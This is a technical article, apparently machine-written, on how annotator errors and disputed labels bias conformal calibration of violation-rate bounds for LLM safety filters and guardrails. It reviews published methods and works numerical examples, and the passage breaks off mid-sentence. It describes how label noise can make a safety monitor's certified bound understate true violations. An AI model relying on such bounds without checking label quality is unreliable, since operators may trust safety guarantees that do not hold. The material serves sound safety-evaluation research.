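# Noisy and disputed violation labels in the conformal calibration of AI safety constraints

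## How a violation-rate bound is calibrated and what its labels must supply

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting an adjustable threshold in a machine-learning system so that the system's average error on new data stays below a level the operator chooses in advance. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Conformal methods work with any model, require no knowledge of its inner workings and assume little about the data, so they suit large language models well. Several groups have recently used them to bound how often a language model, or the filter around it, fails on safety, such as by revealing private information or letting through an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document.

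All of these bounds start from a sample of outputs, each labeled as a violation (the output breaks the stated safety rule) or not. The proofs assume the labels are correct. But the labels come from annotators, who make mistakes and disagree, and from model graders (language models or classifiers that assign labels in place of people). The policies they apply can also be unclear in borderline cases. So a bound can be mathematically valid and still be wrong about the true violation rate. The size of this error can mostly be calculated, starting with the filter.

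### The filter and its loss

A chatbot's safety filter might give each draft answer a risk score. Drafts that score below a threshold go to the user and are called released outputs, and the filter holds back the rest. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of violations that reach users, but it also blocks more harmless answers. The operator wants the highest threshold that still keeps violations under some limit, say 1%.

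To find that setting, the operator collects a calibration set of a few thousand outputs from the kind of traffic the system will face and obtains a label for each. At each candidate threshold, an output's loss is 1 if it is a violation that the filter would release and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the calibration set estimates the risk, which is the share of future outputs that will be violations the filter releases. The estimate can be too low because a sample can contain unusually few violations by chance. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test account for this sampling error in different ways.

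### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, nudge the average loss upwards before comparing it with the limit. With n calibration outputs, a limit α and a loss that never exceeds 1, the operator picks the most permissive threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added term treats the next, unseen output as a released violation. To see why this is enough, suppose the operator could see all n + 1 losses, including the new one, and chose the threshold at which their average just meets the limit. If the new output is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is that average, which is at most α. The operator cannot see the last loss, but assuming its worst value gives a threshold at least as strict, and a stricter filter never releases more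 violations. The limit therefore holds for the threshold the operator can compute.

For 3,000 calibration outputs and a 1% limit, the rule accepts a threshold that releases at most 29 violations. With fewer than 99 outputs, no threshold can qualify based on the data, even if the sample contains no violations, so the rule defaults to the strictest setting.

The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new point, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An operator has only one calibration set, and the risk at the threshold chosen from that set may well exceed the limit. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses, and repeated the calibration over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean risk was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points,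 so many of the individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

The bound is also tight. Under mild extra conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so with 3,000 outputs and a 1% limit it lies between about 0.93% and 1%. This tightness is desirable in a statistical method, but it leaves the threshold little margin to absorb errors in the labels.

### Learn then test and the exact binomial bound

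A safety team that will deploy a single system once may want a statement about that particular system. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides one by testing, for each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis that the threshold's risk exceeds the limit. A p-value measures how surprising the calibration losses would be if that hypothesis were true, and the operator keeps the threshold only if the p-value is small enough.

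The more thresholds are tested, the more likely it is that one whose risk exceeds the limit will pass by chance, so the procedure needs a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of thresholds. Another is to order the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, then test each in turn at the full level δ and stop at the first failure. With either method, the probability that every passing threshold has a risk within the limit is at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

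When the loss is either 0 or 1, the p-value is simple because the number of released violations in the sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends the exact binomial bound for such losses because no other bound is as precise. This bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest true violation rate at which a count at or below the one observed would occur with probability at least δ.

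Learn then test has a further advantage for safety work because it remains valid even if the loss sometimes rises as the filter tightens. Most people want to know the violation rate among released outputs, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes mostly harmless answers. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the filter tightens. Without that property its rule can fail badly, and its inventors construct a case in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that lack this property.

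### A worked example

An operator settles on one threshold and wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of released outputs are violations. The operator draws 3,000 released outputs at random, and annotators label 18 of them (0.6%) as violations.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, a sample of this size would contain 30 violations on average, and 18 or fewer about 1.3% of the time. That is well under 5%, so the operator rejects the hypothesis that the rate exceeds 1%. The exact binomial upper bound on the rate is about 0.89%, so the system passes.

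The threshold passes narrowly, though. It would still pass with 20 labelled violations, but with 21 the bound would rise just above 1%. Conformal risk control would accept 29 from a sample of the same size, because its guarantee is for the average calibration set rather than this one. Multiple testing can lower the limit further. If this threshold were one of 20 tested under the Bonferroni correction, its p-value would have to be below 0.25%, and 18 violations would be too many. If the thresholds were tested in a fixed order, 18 would be few enough, provided that every stricter threshold had already passed.

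Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in practice in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They calibrated a monitor that raises an alarm while a language model is still writing, and controlled the risk of false alarms with either an average guarantee or a high-probability one. On mathematics problems, the monitor caught more wrong answers with the average guarantee than with the high-probability guarantee at the same nominal tolerance. They suggest the high-probability guarantee where a single safety violation would have serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful.

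### What the promises assume

Conformal risk control requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the calibration outputs together with the new output leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Learn then test, in its standard form, has the slightly stronger requirement that the data be independent draws from one distribution. Both conditions fail if users change their habits after launch or if attackers study the filter and adapt.

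They can also fail through the labelling itself. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrate a phishing filter on emails confirmed as legitimate, and point out that these emails are not a random sample. An email gets confirmed because a system cleared it automatically, an analyst looked at it or a customer vouched for it, and each route favours certain emails. They add that, in their setting, if the calibration and deployment distributions of legitimate emails differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event), the limit on false alarms loosens from α to α + ε.

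The assumption that labels are correct is harder to spot because the theorems don't state it. They use the same symbol, Y, for the labels in the calibration set and for the label of the future output that the guarantee is about. If a tired annotator labeled the calibration set, the guarantee applies only to the label that the same tired annotator would have given the future output. The observed label is the one in the calibration set, and the reference label is the one that the bound is meant to be true of, such as the verdict of an expert panel with time to think. The theorem covers observed labels, although readers of a safety report usually take it to cover reference labels.

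### How label errors move the rate

The link between the two takes one line of probability. Let the true rate be the share of outputs that are violations by the reference label. The miss rate is the share of those violations that the labeller marks as safe, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the labeller marks as violations. An output can end up with a violation label in just two ways: it is a violation and the labeller catches it, or it is safe and the labeller flags it by mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives the mixing identity:

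observed rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

In the worked example, if the labellers miss half of all violations and never raise a false alarm, the observed rate is half the true rate. The 18 violation labels in 3,000 are then consistent with a true rate of 1.2%, which is over the limit, so the system has passed a test it should have failed. The upper bound also doubles, from 0.89% on observed labels to roughly 1.8% on reference labels.

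A larger calibration set makes this worse in one respect, because the interval tightens around the wrong rate. With ten times the data and the same labellers, 180 labelled violations in 30,000 outputs would give an upper bound of about 0.68%, while the true rate is still 1.2%. Conformal risk control has the same problem. If labellers miss half the violations at every risk score, a threshold calibrated to a 1% limit gives a true risk of nearly 2%, because the method sets the threshold so that the measured risk is close to the limit.

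Now suppose a system has a true violation rate of 0.1%, and its labellers have a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The 3,000 outputs contain about 3 violations, of which the labellers catch 2.7 on average. They also flag about 30 of the 2,997 safe outputs. The expected total is about 33 labelled violations, which gives an upper bound near 1.5%, so the operator refuses a system whose true rate is a tenth of the limit. With these labellers, the count would be low enough to pass (20 or below) in only about one sample in a hundred.

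When violations are rare, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds almost a full point to the observed violation rate, whereas raising the miss rate by one point lowers it by only one hundredth of the true rate. The errors cancel when the number of missed violations equals the number of false alarms, but this can't be determined from the observed labels alone. Whether label noise pushes real bounds towards safety or away from it is disputed.

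The error rates used in the identity have to be those for the outputs being evaluated. A filter tends to remove blatant violations and let subtle ones through, and subtle violations are presumably the ones that annotators miss. A miss rate measured on unfiltered outputs may therefore be too low for released outputs.

### Three reasons to doubt a label

Measuring a miss rate assumes that each case has a right answer, which is clear for some doubtful labels but much less clear for others.

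The simplest case is a slip, where an annotator misreads the output or the instructions and would change the label on a second look. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the rules that individual annotators seem to follow with the rules behind a gold-standard set of labels. In one of its examples, an annotator misinterpreted what needed a label. The paper classes this as an operational failure and prescribes clearer task instructions. The mixing identity works as written for slips, because the reference label exists and one could in principle measure how often the annotator departs from it.

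Annotators can also disagree because the policy is unclear. In the same paper, some annotators marked an answer as unsafe because the chatbot only deflected a harmful request, and others objected to follow-up questions. The gold standard counts both as safe, but the written policy does not settle either case, and the paper grants that the annotators who objected to deflection have a point. Calling their labels false alarms assumes that the gold standard is right on a question the policy left open. In the worked example, labelling three deflections among the 3,000 outputs as unsafe would be enough to raise the count from 18 to 21 and turn a pass into a refusal. More careful annotators cannot fix this, because someone has to decide what the policy says about these cases and write it down.

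The third reason is a difference in values. The annotators understand both the output and the policy but still disagree about what is acceptable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports this among experts who rated the safety of AI answers on mental health, and describes their disagreement as normative and rooted in different frameworks of judgement. If two experts would stand by opposite verdicts after any amount of discussion, there are two reference labels, each with its own true rate and miss rate. A single bound then has to be relative to someone's verdicts. Choosing whose verdicts count is not a statistical decision, but the organisation that issues the bound can make it.

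Measuring how often each of the three occurs in real annotation data requires more than a calibration set, because all three appear there in the same way, as a 0 where someone else would have put a 1, or the reverse.

### Where the labels of recent certificates came from

Safety certificates from 2026 differ a good deal in this respect. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify guardrails made from a general-purpose language model and a system prompt telling it to block or allow. They keep only prompts for which an upper confidence bound on the missed-attack rate, built from exact binomial bounds, is below the limit. Their labels come mainly from existing datasets. Some labels are close to correct by construction, such as those in BIPIA, a benchmark of hidden instructions in documents, where an example is malicious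 because someone planted an instruction in it. Others rest on judgement, such as the labels for privacy violations taken from BeaverTails, a human-preference dataset.

Every prompt they certified also stayed within its limit on a separate test set, which is good evidence that the statistics work. This doesn't show whether the labels are correct, because the test set's labels come from the same source, with whatever errors that source has. Their discussion of limitations covers shifts in the attack mix, attackers who adapt and small samples, but not label error.

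*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses no separate labels. It defines the risk of an output as 1 minus the probability that a guardrail model, Llama Guard 3 in most of its experiments, assigns to the category "safe". Its theorem gives a high-probability bound on that risk, and its experiments confirm the bound, also using scores from a guardrail model. Under this definition the bound has no label error, because the guardrail's score is the reference. Interpreting it as a bound on what a human panel would call unsafe requires the guardrail's miss and false alarm rates, which have to come from another source.

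The same holds for *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), in which Davidov, Feldman and colleagues bound how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They count an answer as unsafe if an automatic audit function flags it. They mention that a well-aligned model may produce an unsafe answer about once in a million tries. At that rate, an audit function with a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand would raise about a hundred false flags for every real violation.

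## The view that noisy labels can be used as they are

False alarms make a violation-rate bound higher than it needs to be, so the bound is still correct but conservative. If label errors usually raised the bound, an operator could calibrate on the annotators' labels unchanged and lose only some harmless answers.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that noisy labels can usually be used as they are. They conclude that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels", and that a correction is needed only for pathological data or noise. Two of them, Stephen Bates and Anastasios Angelopoulos, also helped to develop conformal risk control and learn then test. Using the labels uncorrected also avoids having to estimate how often labellers err, which most corrections require, and a wrong estimate can itself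 invalidate the bound.

### Why random errors make the threshold more cautious

Their results concern conformal prediction in its original form. A classifier outputs a set of candidate labels, and the user wants the set to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A score measures how badly a label fits an input. The method computes the score of the recorded label for every calibration example and finds the cut-off that about 90% of those scores fall below. The set for a new input contains every label that scores below the cut-off.

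A wrong label usually fits the input worse than the right one, so its score is higher. A few wrong labels in the calibration set therefore raise the cut-off and enlarge the prediction sets. Sets large enough to contain 90% of the noisy labels will contain more than 90% of the correct ones, since the correct ones tend to score lower. Noise like this is dispersive, meaning that it adds variability to the labels without pushing them towards one answer.

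The simplest theorem in the paper covers uniform flips, where an annotator records the right class with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of K classes at random. The score of a label is the total probability that the classifier gives to that label and to every class it ranks higher. The classifier has to rank the classes in the right order, but its probabilities can be wrong. Under these conditions, prediction sets calibrated on the noisy labels contain the correct label at least as often as the target rate.

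The proof looks at the k classes that the classifier ranks highest for a given input. If they contain the correct label with probability P, they contain the noisy label with probability

(1 − ε) × P + ε × k/K.

Because the top k classes are the most probable, P is at least k/K, so coverage of the noisy label can't be larger than P. Suppose there are ten classes, ε is 10%, and the top two classes contain the correct label 90% of the time. They then contain the noisy label 83% of the time. To reach 90% on noisy labels, the method has to add classes, which raises coverage of the correct label above 90%.

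Another common score, 1 minus the predicted probability of the label, needs stronger conditions. The classifier must output the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and ε may not exceed (1 − 1/K)², which is 81% for ten classes and 25% for two.

People don't make mistakes uniformly at random, so Einbinder and colleagues also tested the claim on human errors. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 small photographs, each assigned to one of ten classes by about 50 annotators, with the majority vote as the reference label. They calibrated on 2,000 images using a single annotator's label for each, and measured coverage of the majority vote on the other 8,000. The single-annotator labels differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. Coverage was 90% with clean calibration labels, as intended, and about 93% with the single-annotator labels, which also produced larger prediction sets.

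A second test used photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10. The average over all raters was the reference, and the average over 10 randomly chosen raters was the noisy label. Intervals calibrated on the 10-rater averages were again wider than necessary and contained the full average more than the targeted 90% of the time. Safety work often similarly uses a small group of annotators in place of a large panel.

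The 2022 preprint left open whether conformal risk control is robust in the same way. The 2024 journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, extends the analysis to general losses. For any loss, the argument requires only that the expected loss on the observed labels be at least as large as the expected loss on the reference labels at every threshold the method might choose. Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss on the observed labels within the limit, so the expected loss on the reference labels is within it too. The number of classes and the shape of the score no longer matter. Whether the inequality holds for violation labels depends on the labellers' two error rates.

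### The break-even rate

For a violation loss, the inequality means that the released outputs must contain at least as many false alarms as missed violations. By the mixing identity from the previous section, the observed rate exceeds the true rate only when

true rate < false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + miss rate).

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. When the true violation rate is below it, label errors inflate the measured rate and the bound is conservative. When the true rate is above it, the errors remove more violations from the count than they add.

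Uniform flips make the miss rate (violations labeled safe) equal to the false alarm rate (safe cases labeled as violations), so the break-even rate is 50%. No operator would consider releasing a system that breaks the rules half the time, so when flips are uniform, noisy labels can be used as they are in every practical case.

When the false alarm and miss rates differ, the break-even rate varies widely. Labellers with a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% have a break-even rate of about 9%, well above a 1% limit. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the miss rate 40%, the break-even rate is about 0.25%. Labellers of this second kind can make a bound too low, even though they may look more accurate overall. In a set with 1% violations, they get about 0.5% of labels wrong, against about 1.1% for the first kind.

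An operator doesn't know the true rate but can compare the break-even rate with the limit. As long as labellers flag violations more often than they flag safe outputs, a higher true rate produces a higher observed rate. So if the limit is below the break-even rate, any system whose true rate is over the limit also has an observed rate over the limit, and the test rejects it as reliably as it would with perfect labels.

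The labellers with a 0.1% false alarm rate and a 40% miss rate fail this check at a 1% limit. With these labellers, a system whose true violation rate is exactly 1% has an observed rate of about 0.7%, or 21 violation labels among 3,000 released outputs on average. The exact binomial test in the worked example accepts up to 20, so the system passes nearly half the time, although the test is supposed to pass it at most 5% of the time.

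More false alarms would restore the bound, but too many would make even a system with no violations fail. With a miss rate of 40%, the false alarm rate must be at least about 0.4% for the break-even rate to reach 1%. At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, however, a system with no violations would receive 21 violation labels on average and fail about half the time. Labels with this miss rate can therefore be used as they are only if the false alarm rate falls in the narrow range between about 0.4% and 0.7%. A larger calibration set moves the upper end of that range towards 1% but never past it, because above 1% the false alarms alone would exceed the limit.

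### Random flips in recent experiments

Three papers from 2026 tested how random label errors affect conformal methods for language models. In each, the system can decline to answer or to release an output, and the method limits the error rate among the answers or outputs the system does release. Such an error corresponds to a released violation in a safety filter.

The clearest test is by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*. Their method decides when to trust a language model that picks the better of two chatbot answers. It accepts a verdict only if the model's uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold, and aims to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below 10%. They randomly flipped up to 20% of the human preferences in the calibration set and left the test labels clean, so the reported risks are true risks.

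With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the error rate fell from 9.8% with no labels flipped to 5.3% with 5% flipped and 0.3% with 10% flipped. The share of verdicts the method accepted also fell, from 50.6% to 46.7% and then to 13.7%. The same happened with all four judges on all three benchmarks. With 20% of labels flipped, the method accepted at most 0.4% of verdicts for any combination of judge and benchmark. Badshah and colleagues consider this the desirable way to fail, because the method abstains instead of passing on unreliable verdicts.

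The mixing identity predicts these numbers well. With 5% symmetric flips, an observed error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of (10 − 5)/90, or about 5.6%. The twelve measured risks at that flip rate lie between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% flips, even a judge that never errs has an observed error rate of 10%, which equals the limit, so the method can accept verdicts only when a calibration set happens to contain few flips. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic holds in practice, but it is not evidence about the errors of real annotators because the flips were artificial.

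*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse on a benchmark of school science questions. The method sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones, and also aims for an error rate of at most 10%. When the researchers flipped 10% of the calibration labels, a small Qwen model went from answering 84.9% of the questions to answering 8.5%, and the share of trials that exceeded the error limit fell from 11% to zero.

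Salem and colleagues seem to have run the noise test with ordinary single-threshold calibration, although they attribute the result to their hierarchical method. The figures without noise match those they report for ordinary calibration, whereas the hierarchical method answers only 47.8% of questions without noise. They also don't state whether the test labels were clean, but the labels probably were. With 5% flips they report an error rate of 2.8%, and random flips in the test labels would have raised the measured rate to at least about 5%.

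In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) report what looks like a different pattern. Their method monitors a model that keeps learning after deployment, and an automatic verifier marks each output as correct or not. In a simulation with a limit of 30%, they flipped the verifier's signal at random. As the flip rate increased from zero to 20%, the average error rate among released outputs rose slightly, from 19.1% to 21.7%, and the share of outputs released fell from 59.8% to 35.0%.

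The rise in risk probably reflects the flipped labels rather than more true errors, in which case it doesn't count against the view. Khosravi and Huo define risk by the verifier's signal and explain the result by saying that their theory applies to the noisy signal, so the reported rate appears to include the flips. A stricter threshold should also release safer outputs, so it is hard to see why the true error rate would rise. If the reported rate does include the flips, the true error rate at 20% flips is about (21.7 − 20)/60, or 2.8%, which would be a sharp fall, as in the other two experiments.

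All three experiments support the claim that symmetric random errors make calibration conservative. They also show that the method stops being useful once the flip rate approaches the limit, which was 10% or 30% in these tests. With a lower limit of 1%, a false alarm rate of about 1% is enough to cause this, as the previous section showed.

### When the noise runs the other way

Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They prove that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, there is a score function for which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean ones. They describe such a score as adversarially chosen, and it would be a strange choice for classifying photographs.

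The score that the paper sets aside as adversarial is an ordinary choice in safety calibration. In the paper's proof, the score is 0 for labels that the noise makes more common and 1 for all others. If annotators miss more violations than they wrongly report, the noise makes "safe" more common and "violation" rarer. The score is then 0 for a safe output and 1 for a violation, which is exactly the loss that a safety filter is calibrated on.

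One of their simulations comes close to this. They generated data with ten classes, corrupted 5% of the labels in several ways and set a coverage target of 90%. Uniform flips raised coverage to around 94% for a classifier that knew the true label probabilities. Coverage also stayed above the target when the corruption confused similar classes, though no theorem covers that case. But when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most frequent one, coverage fell below 90%.

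Missing a violation is this kind of relabelling, because violations are rare and safe outputs are frequent. If annotators miss violations but raise no false alarms, the break-even rate is zero, so the measured rate is too low whatever the true rate is. Einbinder and colleagues call this pattern "not uncommon in medical applications", where annotators are likely to mark a rare abnormal case as normal. That observation is hard to reconcile with their general advice that only pathological noise needs a correction.

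Their simulations with numerical labels show the same divide. Intervals were too wide when noise pushed values away from the average, and too narrow when it pulled values towards the average, which they call contractive noise. Missed violations are contractive in this sense because they replace the rare label with the common one, making the labels less varied than they should be.

Another of their simulations is relevant when the labeller and the filter tend to make the same mistakes. They took examples that the classifier had got wrong and changed the labels to the classifier's best guess, so that its mistakes looked correct. Coverage fell to between 85% and 87%, depending on the score. They regard such noise as unlikely without a malicious attacker. But similar noise could arise without malice from an annotator who can see the filter's verdict and tends to go along with it, or from a model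 grader trained on much the same data as the filter.

They do suggest reserving part of the permitted error for noise in cases where it might be harmful. If the distributions of noisy and clean labels differ by at most a known amount in total variation distance, adjusting the target level restores the guarantee for any score. They doubt that this is much use in practice, because the distance is hard to estimate. When violations are rare, the adjustment can also use up the permitted error, since a distance of one percentage point would take up the whole of a 1% limit.

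The three experiments from 2026 flip labels at random, so they don't test any of these unfavourable patterns. When violations are rare, nearly all random flips would fall on safe outputs and create false alarms, which is the favourable case. Badshah and colleagues also evaluate their method on a safety dataset, but they don't include it in the noise test. Khosravi and Huo say that imperfect verifiers and model graders are outside the scope of their experiments.

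The errors in CIFAR-10H came from human annotators, but the task made them unlikely to do harm. Its ten classes are equally common, so a tired or hurried annotator has no default label. Someone who reads thousands of harmless chatbot answers in a row does have one, and will usually choose "safe" when their attention lapses. An operator who wants to use such labels uncorrected needs some evidence that false alarms outnumber misses among the released outputs. If 1% of those outputs are true violations, the false alarm rate must be more than 1/99 of the miss rate. This is a weak requirement, but a low overall error rate doesn't show that the labels meet it.

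## The view that calibration should be corrected with a model of the label errors

Several groups of statisticians favour building a model of the label errors into the calibration. An operator who knows how often labellers miss violations and how often they raise false alarms can estimate the true violation rate from the observed one, and use that estimate to set the threshold.

Supporters of this view mainly object that uncorrected labels make prediction sets larger than necessary. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, replaced 20% of the calibration labels in four medical image datasets with random ones. With a target of 90% coverage, uncorrected calibration produced between 95% and 98%. On images of kidney cells with eight possible classes, the average prediction set grew from 3.5 classes to 5.1. A correction that used the known noise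 level reduced it to 3.9.

The other complaint is that uncorrected calibration can be invalid, as it is when labellers miss more violations than they falsely report. The proposed corrections differ in how much they assume about the errors, and those that assume the least have the greatest drawbacks.

### Assuming only a limit on the number of errors

The most cautious correction assumes nothing about which labels are wrong. Every released violation carries either a violation label, in which case it counts towards the observed risk, or a safe label. Therefore

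true risk ≤ observed risk + share of outputs that are released violations labelled safe.

If the operator knows that this last share is at most η, calibrating the observed risk to α − η keeps the true risk within α. If α is 1% and η is 0.2%, conformal risk control would allow at most 23 labelled violations among 3,000 outputs instead of 29.

Often the operator knows only that up to 5% of the labels may be wrong. All of those could be released violations labelled safe, so the adjusted limit is 1% − 5%, or −4%. Only a threshold that holds back every output meets that limit, even with a larger calibration set.

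The general version of this correction uses the total variation distance ε between clean and noisy data. Calibrating to a level α′ on noisy labels allows an error rate of up to about α′ + ε on clean ones, so keeping the clean error rate within α requires α′ = α − nε/(n + 1). The 2022 preprint by Einbinder and colleagues gives the adjusted level as α + nε/(n + 1), but the plus sign appears to be a misprint, since it would loosen the target as the noise grows. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a worst-case coverage of (1 − α) − ε, which also implies a stricter level.

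A limit on the miss rate is far more useful than a limit on the total number of errors. If labellers miss at most a share m of the released violations, the observed risk is at least (1 − m) times the true risk, so the operator can calibrate to α × (1 − m). If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the output, the miss rate is 5% and the target falls only from 1% to 0.95%. In the worked example with 18 labelled violations among 3,000 released outputs, the system would still pass if the miss rate were known to be at most about 11%. The target is 0.95% rather than −4% only because this calculation assumes that errors don't concentrate on violations.

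### Calculating how far coverage is off

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) calculates the exact effect of label errors. It mostly studies a guarantee that holds for each class separately. For a safety filter, this could mean holding back at least 90% of true violations. The operator has to calibrate the filter on outputs labelled as violations, some of which are not violations.

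Sesia and colleagues define the coverage inflation factor at a given threshold as the share of true violations the filter catches minus the share of labelled violations it catches. They prove in their first theorem that true coverage is at least the target plus the expected value of this factor, and exceeds that sum by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples with the label in question. The theorem holds for any kind of label error. The filter is stricter than necessary if the factor is positive, and may catch fewer violations than the target if it is negative.

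The factor can be large when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are violations, and labellers miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs. They then label 189 outputs as violations, of which 90 are real and 99 are safe. If the label errors fall at random within each class, a filter that catches 95% of true violations and holds back 10% of safe outputs will hold back about 95 of those 189, so it appears to catch only 50%. Even a filter that caught every true violation would have to hold back around 80% of all safe outputs to catch 90% of the labelled violations.

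Estimating the factor without a clean label for every output requires assuming that, given the true label, the observed label doesn't depend on the input. The outputs labelled as violations are then a mixture of typical violations and typical safe outputs, in the ratio 90 to 99 in this example. Anyone who knows the proportions can undo the mixing. With more than two classes, this means inverting the matrix of proportions.

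The adaptive algorithm adds the estimated inflation factor to the measured coverage at each threshold, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and picks the least strict threshold that reaches the target. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Uncorrected calibration is safe only under conditions on the classifier's scores that Sesia and colleagues say are hard to check.

If the noise level is unknown, it can be estimated by comparing the classifier's accuracy on noisy labels with its accuracy on a small clean sample. In simulations, using this estimate worked almost as well as using the true level. A more rigorous version uses a confidence interval for the noise level, but it needed many clean labels to produce much smaller prediction sets than uncorrected calibration.

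They also tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the photograph dataset that Einbinder and colleagues had used. They assumed that all wrong labels were equally likely, which is unrealistic for human errors. The corrected sets still reached the 90% target and were smaller than the uncorrected ones.

Rare violations are a much harder case because the allowance for sampling error depends on the size of the smallest class. If 1% of 3,000 outputs are violations and 1% of the labels are replaced at random, about 45 outputs will have a violation label, and the formula gives an allowance of roughly 35 percentage points. A filter with a 90% target would then normally have to hold back everything. An optimistic variant of the algorithm uses the less strict of the corrected and uncorrected thresholds, so here it would usually return the uncorrected one.

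### Measuring how different the bad data are

Clarkson and colleagues assume that a share ε of the calibration data comes from a contaminating distribution. They prove that coverage on clean data differs from the target by at most ε times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the clean and contaminated scores, plus 1/(n + 1) on the upper side. This distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Contamination has no effect on coverage if the two score distributions are the same, and the result reduces to the worst-case bound if the distance is 1, its maximum.

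Contamination can make coverage too high or too low, depending on whether it adds variability, as in the simulations with numerical labels by Einbinder and colleagues. In a simulated regression problem with 20% of the data contaminated, coverage rose above 90% when the contaminated data were more variable than the clean data and fell below 90% when they were less variable.

For classification, Clarkson and colleagues propose a correction that also inverts the mixing, under the same assumption that label errors don't depend on the input. It controls average coverage over all classes, which suits a limit on released violations better than a separate guarantee for each class. For the same 3,000 outputs with 1% of labels replaced, their formula gives an allowance of only about 0.04 percentage points if a released violation counts as a coverage failure, which fits within even a 1% limit. However,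 the operator must know the noise rates, and they concede that assuming a known noise level is "not very realistic".

They tested the correction on CIFAR-10N, in which three paid annotators labelled each of 50,000 photographs. They used noise rates that earlier researchers had estimated for the dataset. Of the first annotator's labels, 17% were wrong. Uncorrected calibration on these labels covered 97.3% of the true labels with 3.0 classes per set, while corrected calibration covered 90.2% with 1.7. In the noisiest version, which used a wrong label whenever any annotator had given one, 40% of the labels were wrong. The correction reduced coverage from 99.0% to 91.7% and the average set size from 5.5 classes to 2.2.

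### Subtracting random labels

The simplest correction assumes uniform flips, with a known share ε of random labels. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, call their method noise-aware conformal prediction. It rests on the same identity as the robustness proof for such flips:

noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × coverage of a random label.

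The calibration set gives the noisy coverage directly. The coverage of a random label is the average size of the prediction sets divided by the number of classes, so it can be computed without labels. The identity then gives the clean coverage at every threshold.

With ten classes, ε of 0.2 and a threshold at which the sets contain three classes on average, a random label falls in the set 30% of the time. If clean coverage is 90%, noisy coverage is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. An operator who ignores the noise sees 78% and raises the threshold. Even when the sets contain every true label, they must include half of all classes on average before noisy coverage reaches 90%.

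Penso and colleagues found almost exactly this. With 20% noise and no correction, the sets contained 5.1 of 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and 503 of 1,000 on ImageNet. With clean labels, the ImageNet sets contained 17 classes. The noise-aware method, which includes an allowance for sampling error, produced sets of 21 classes with 91.9% coverage. The allowances of Sesia and colleagues and of Clarkson and colleagues were so large on ImageNet that their methods returned all 1,000 classes.

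A safety label has only two classes, which favours the method of Clarkson and colleagues. The noise-aware allowance doesn't grow with the number of classes, but it remains even when there is no noise. At 95% confidence and with 3,000 outputs, it is at least 2.7 percentage points, too much for a 1% limit. An operator would need about 22,000 outputs to reduce it to 1 percentage point, even with perfect labels and no violations in the sample. The exact binomial bound needs only 299 outputs in that case. The noise-aware allowance is larger because it has to hold at all thresholds at once and doesn't shrink for rare events.

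A wrong value of ε can also make the correction unsafe. In the ten-class example, suppose the operator assumes 20% noise but the true level is 10%. The threshold with 78% noisy coverage then has a clean coverage of about 83%, while the operator believes it is 90%. The danger here comes from overstating the noise, because the method then attributes some of the classifier's errors to wrong labels.

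For violation labels, rearranging the mixing identity gives

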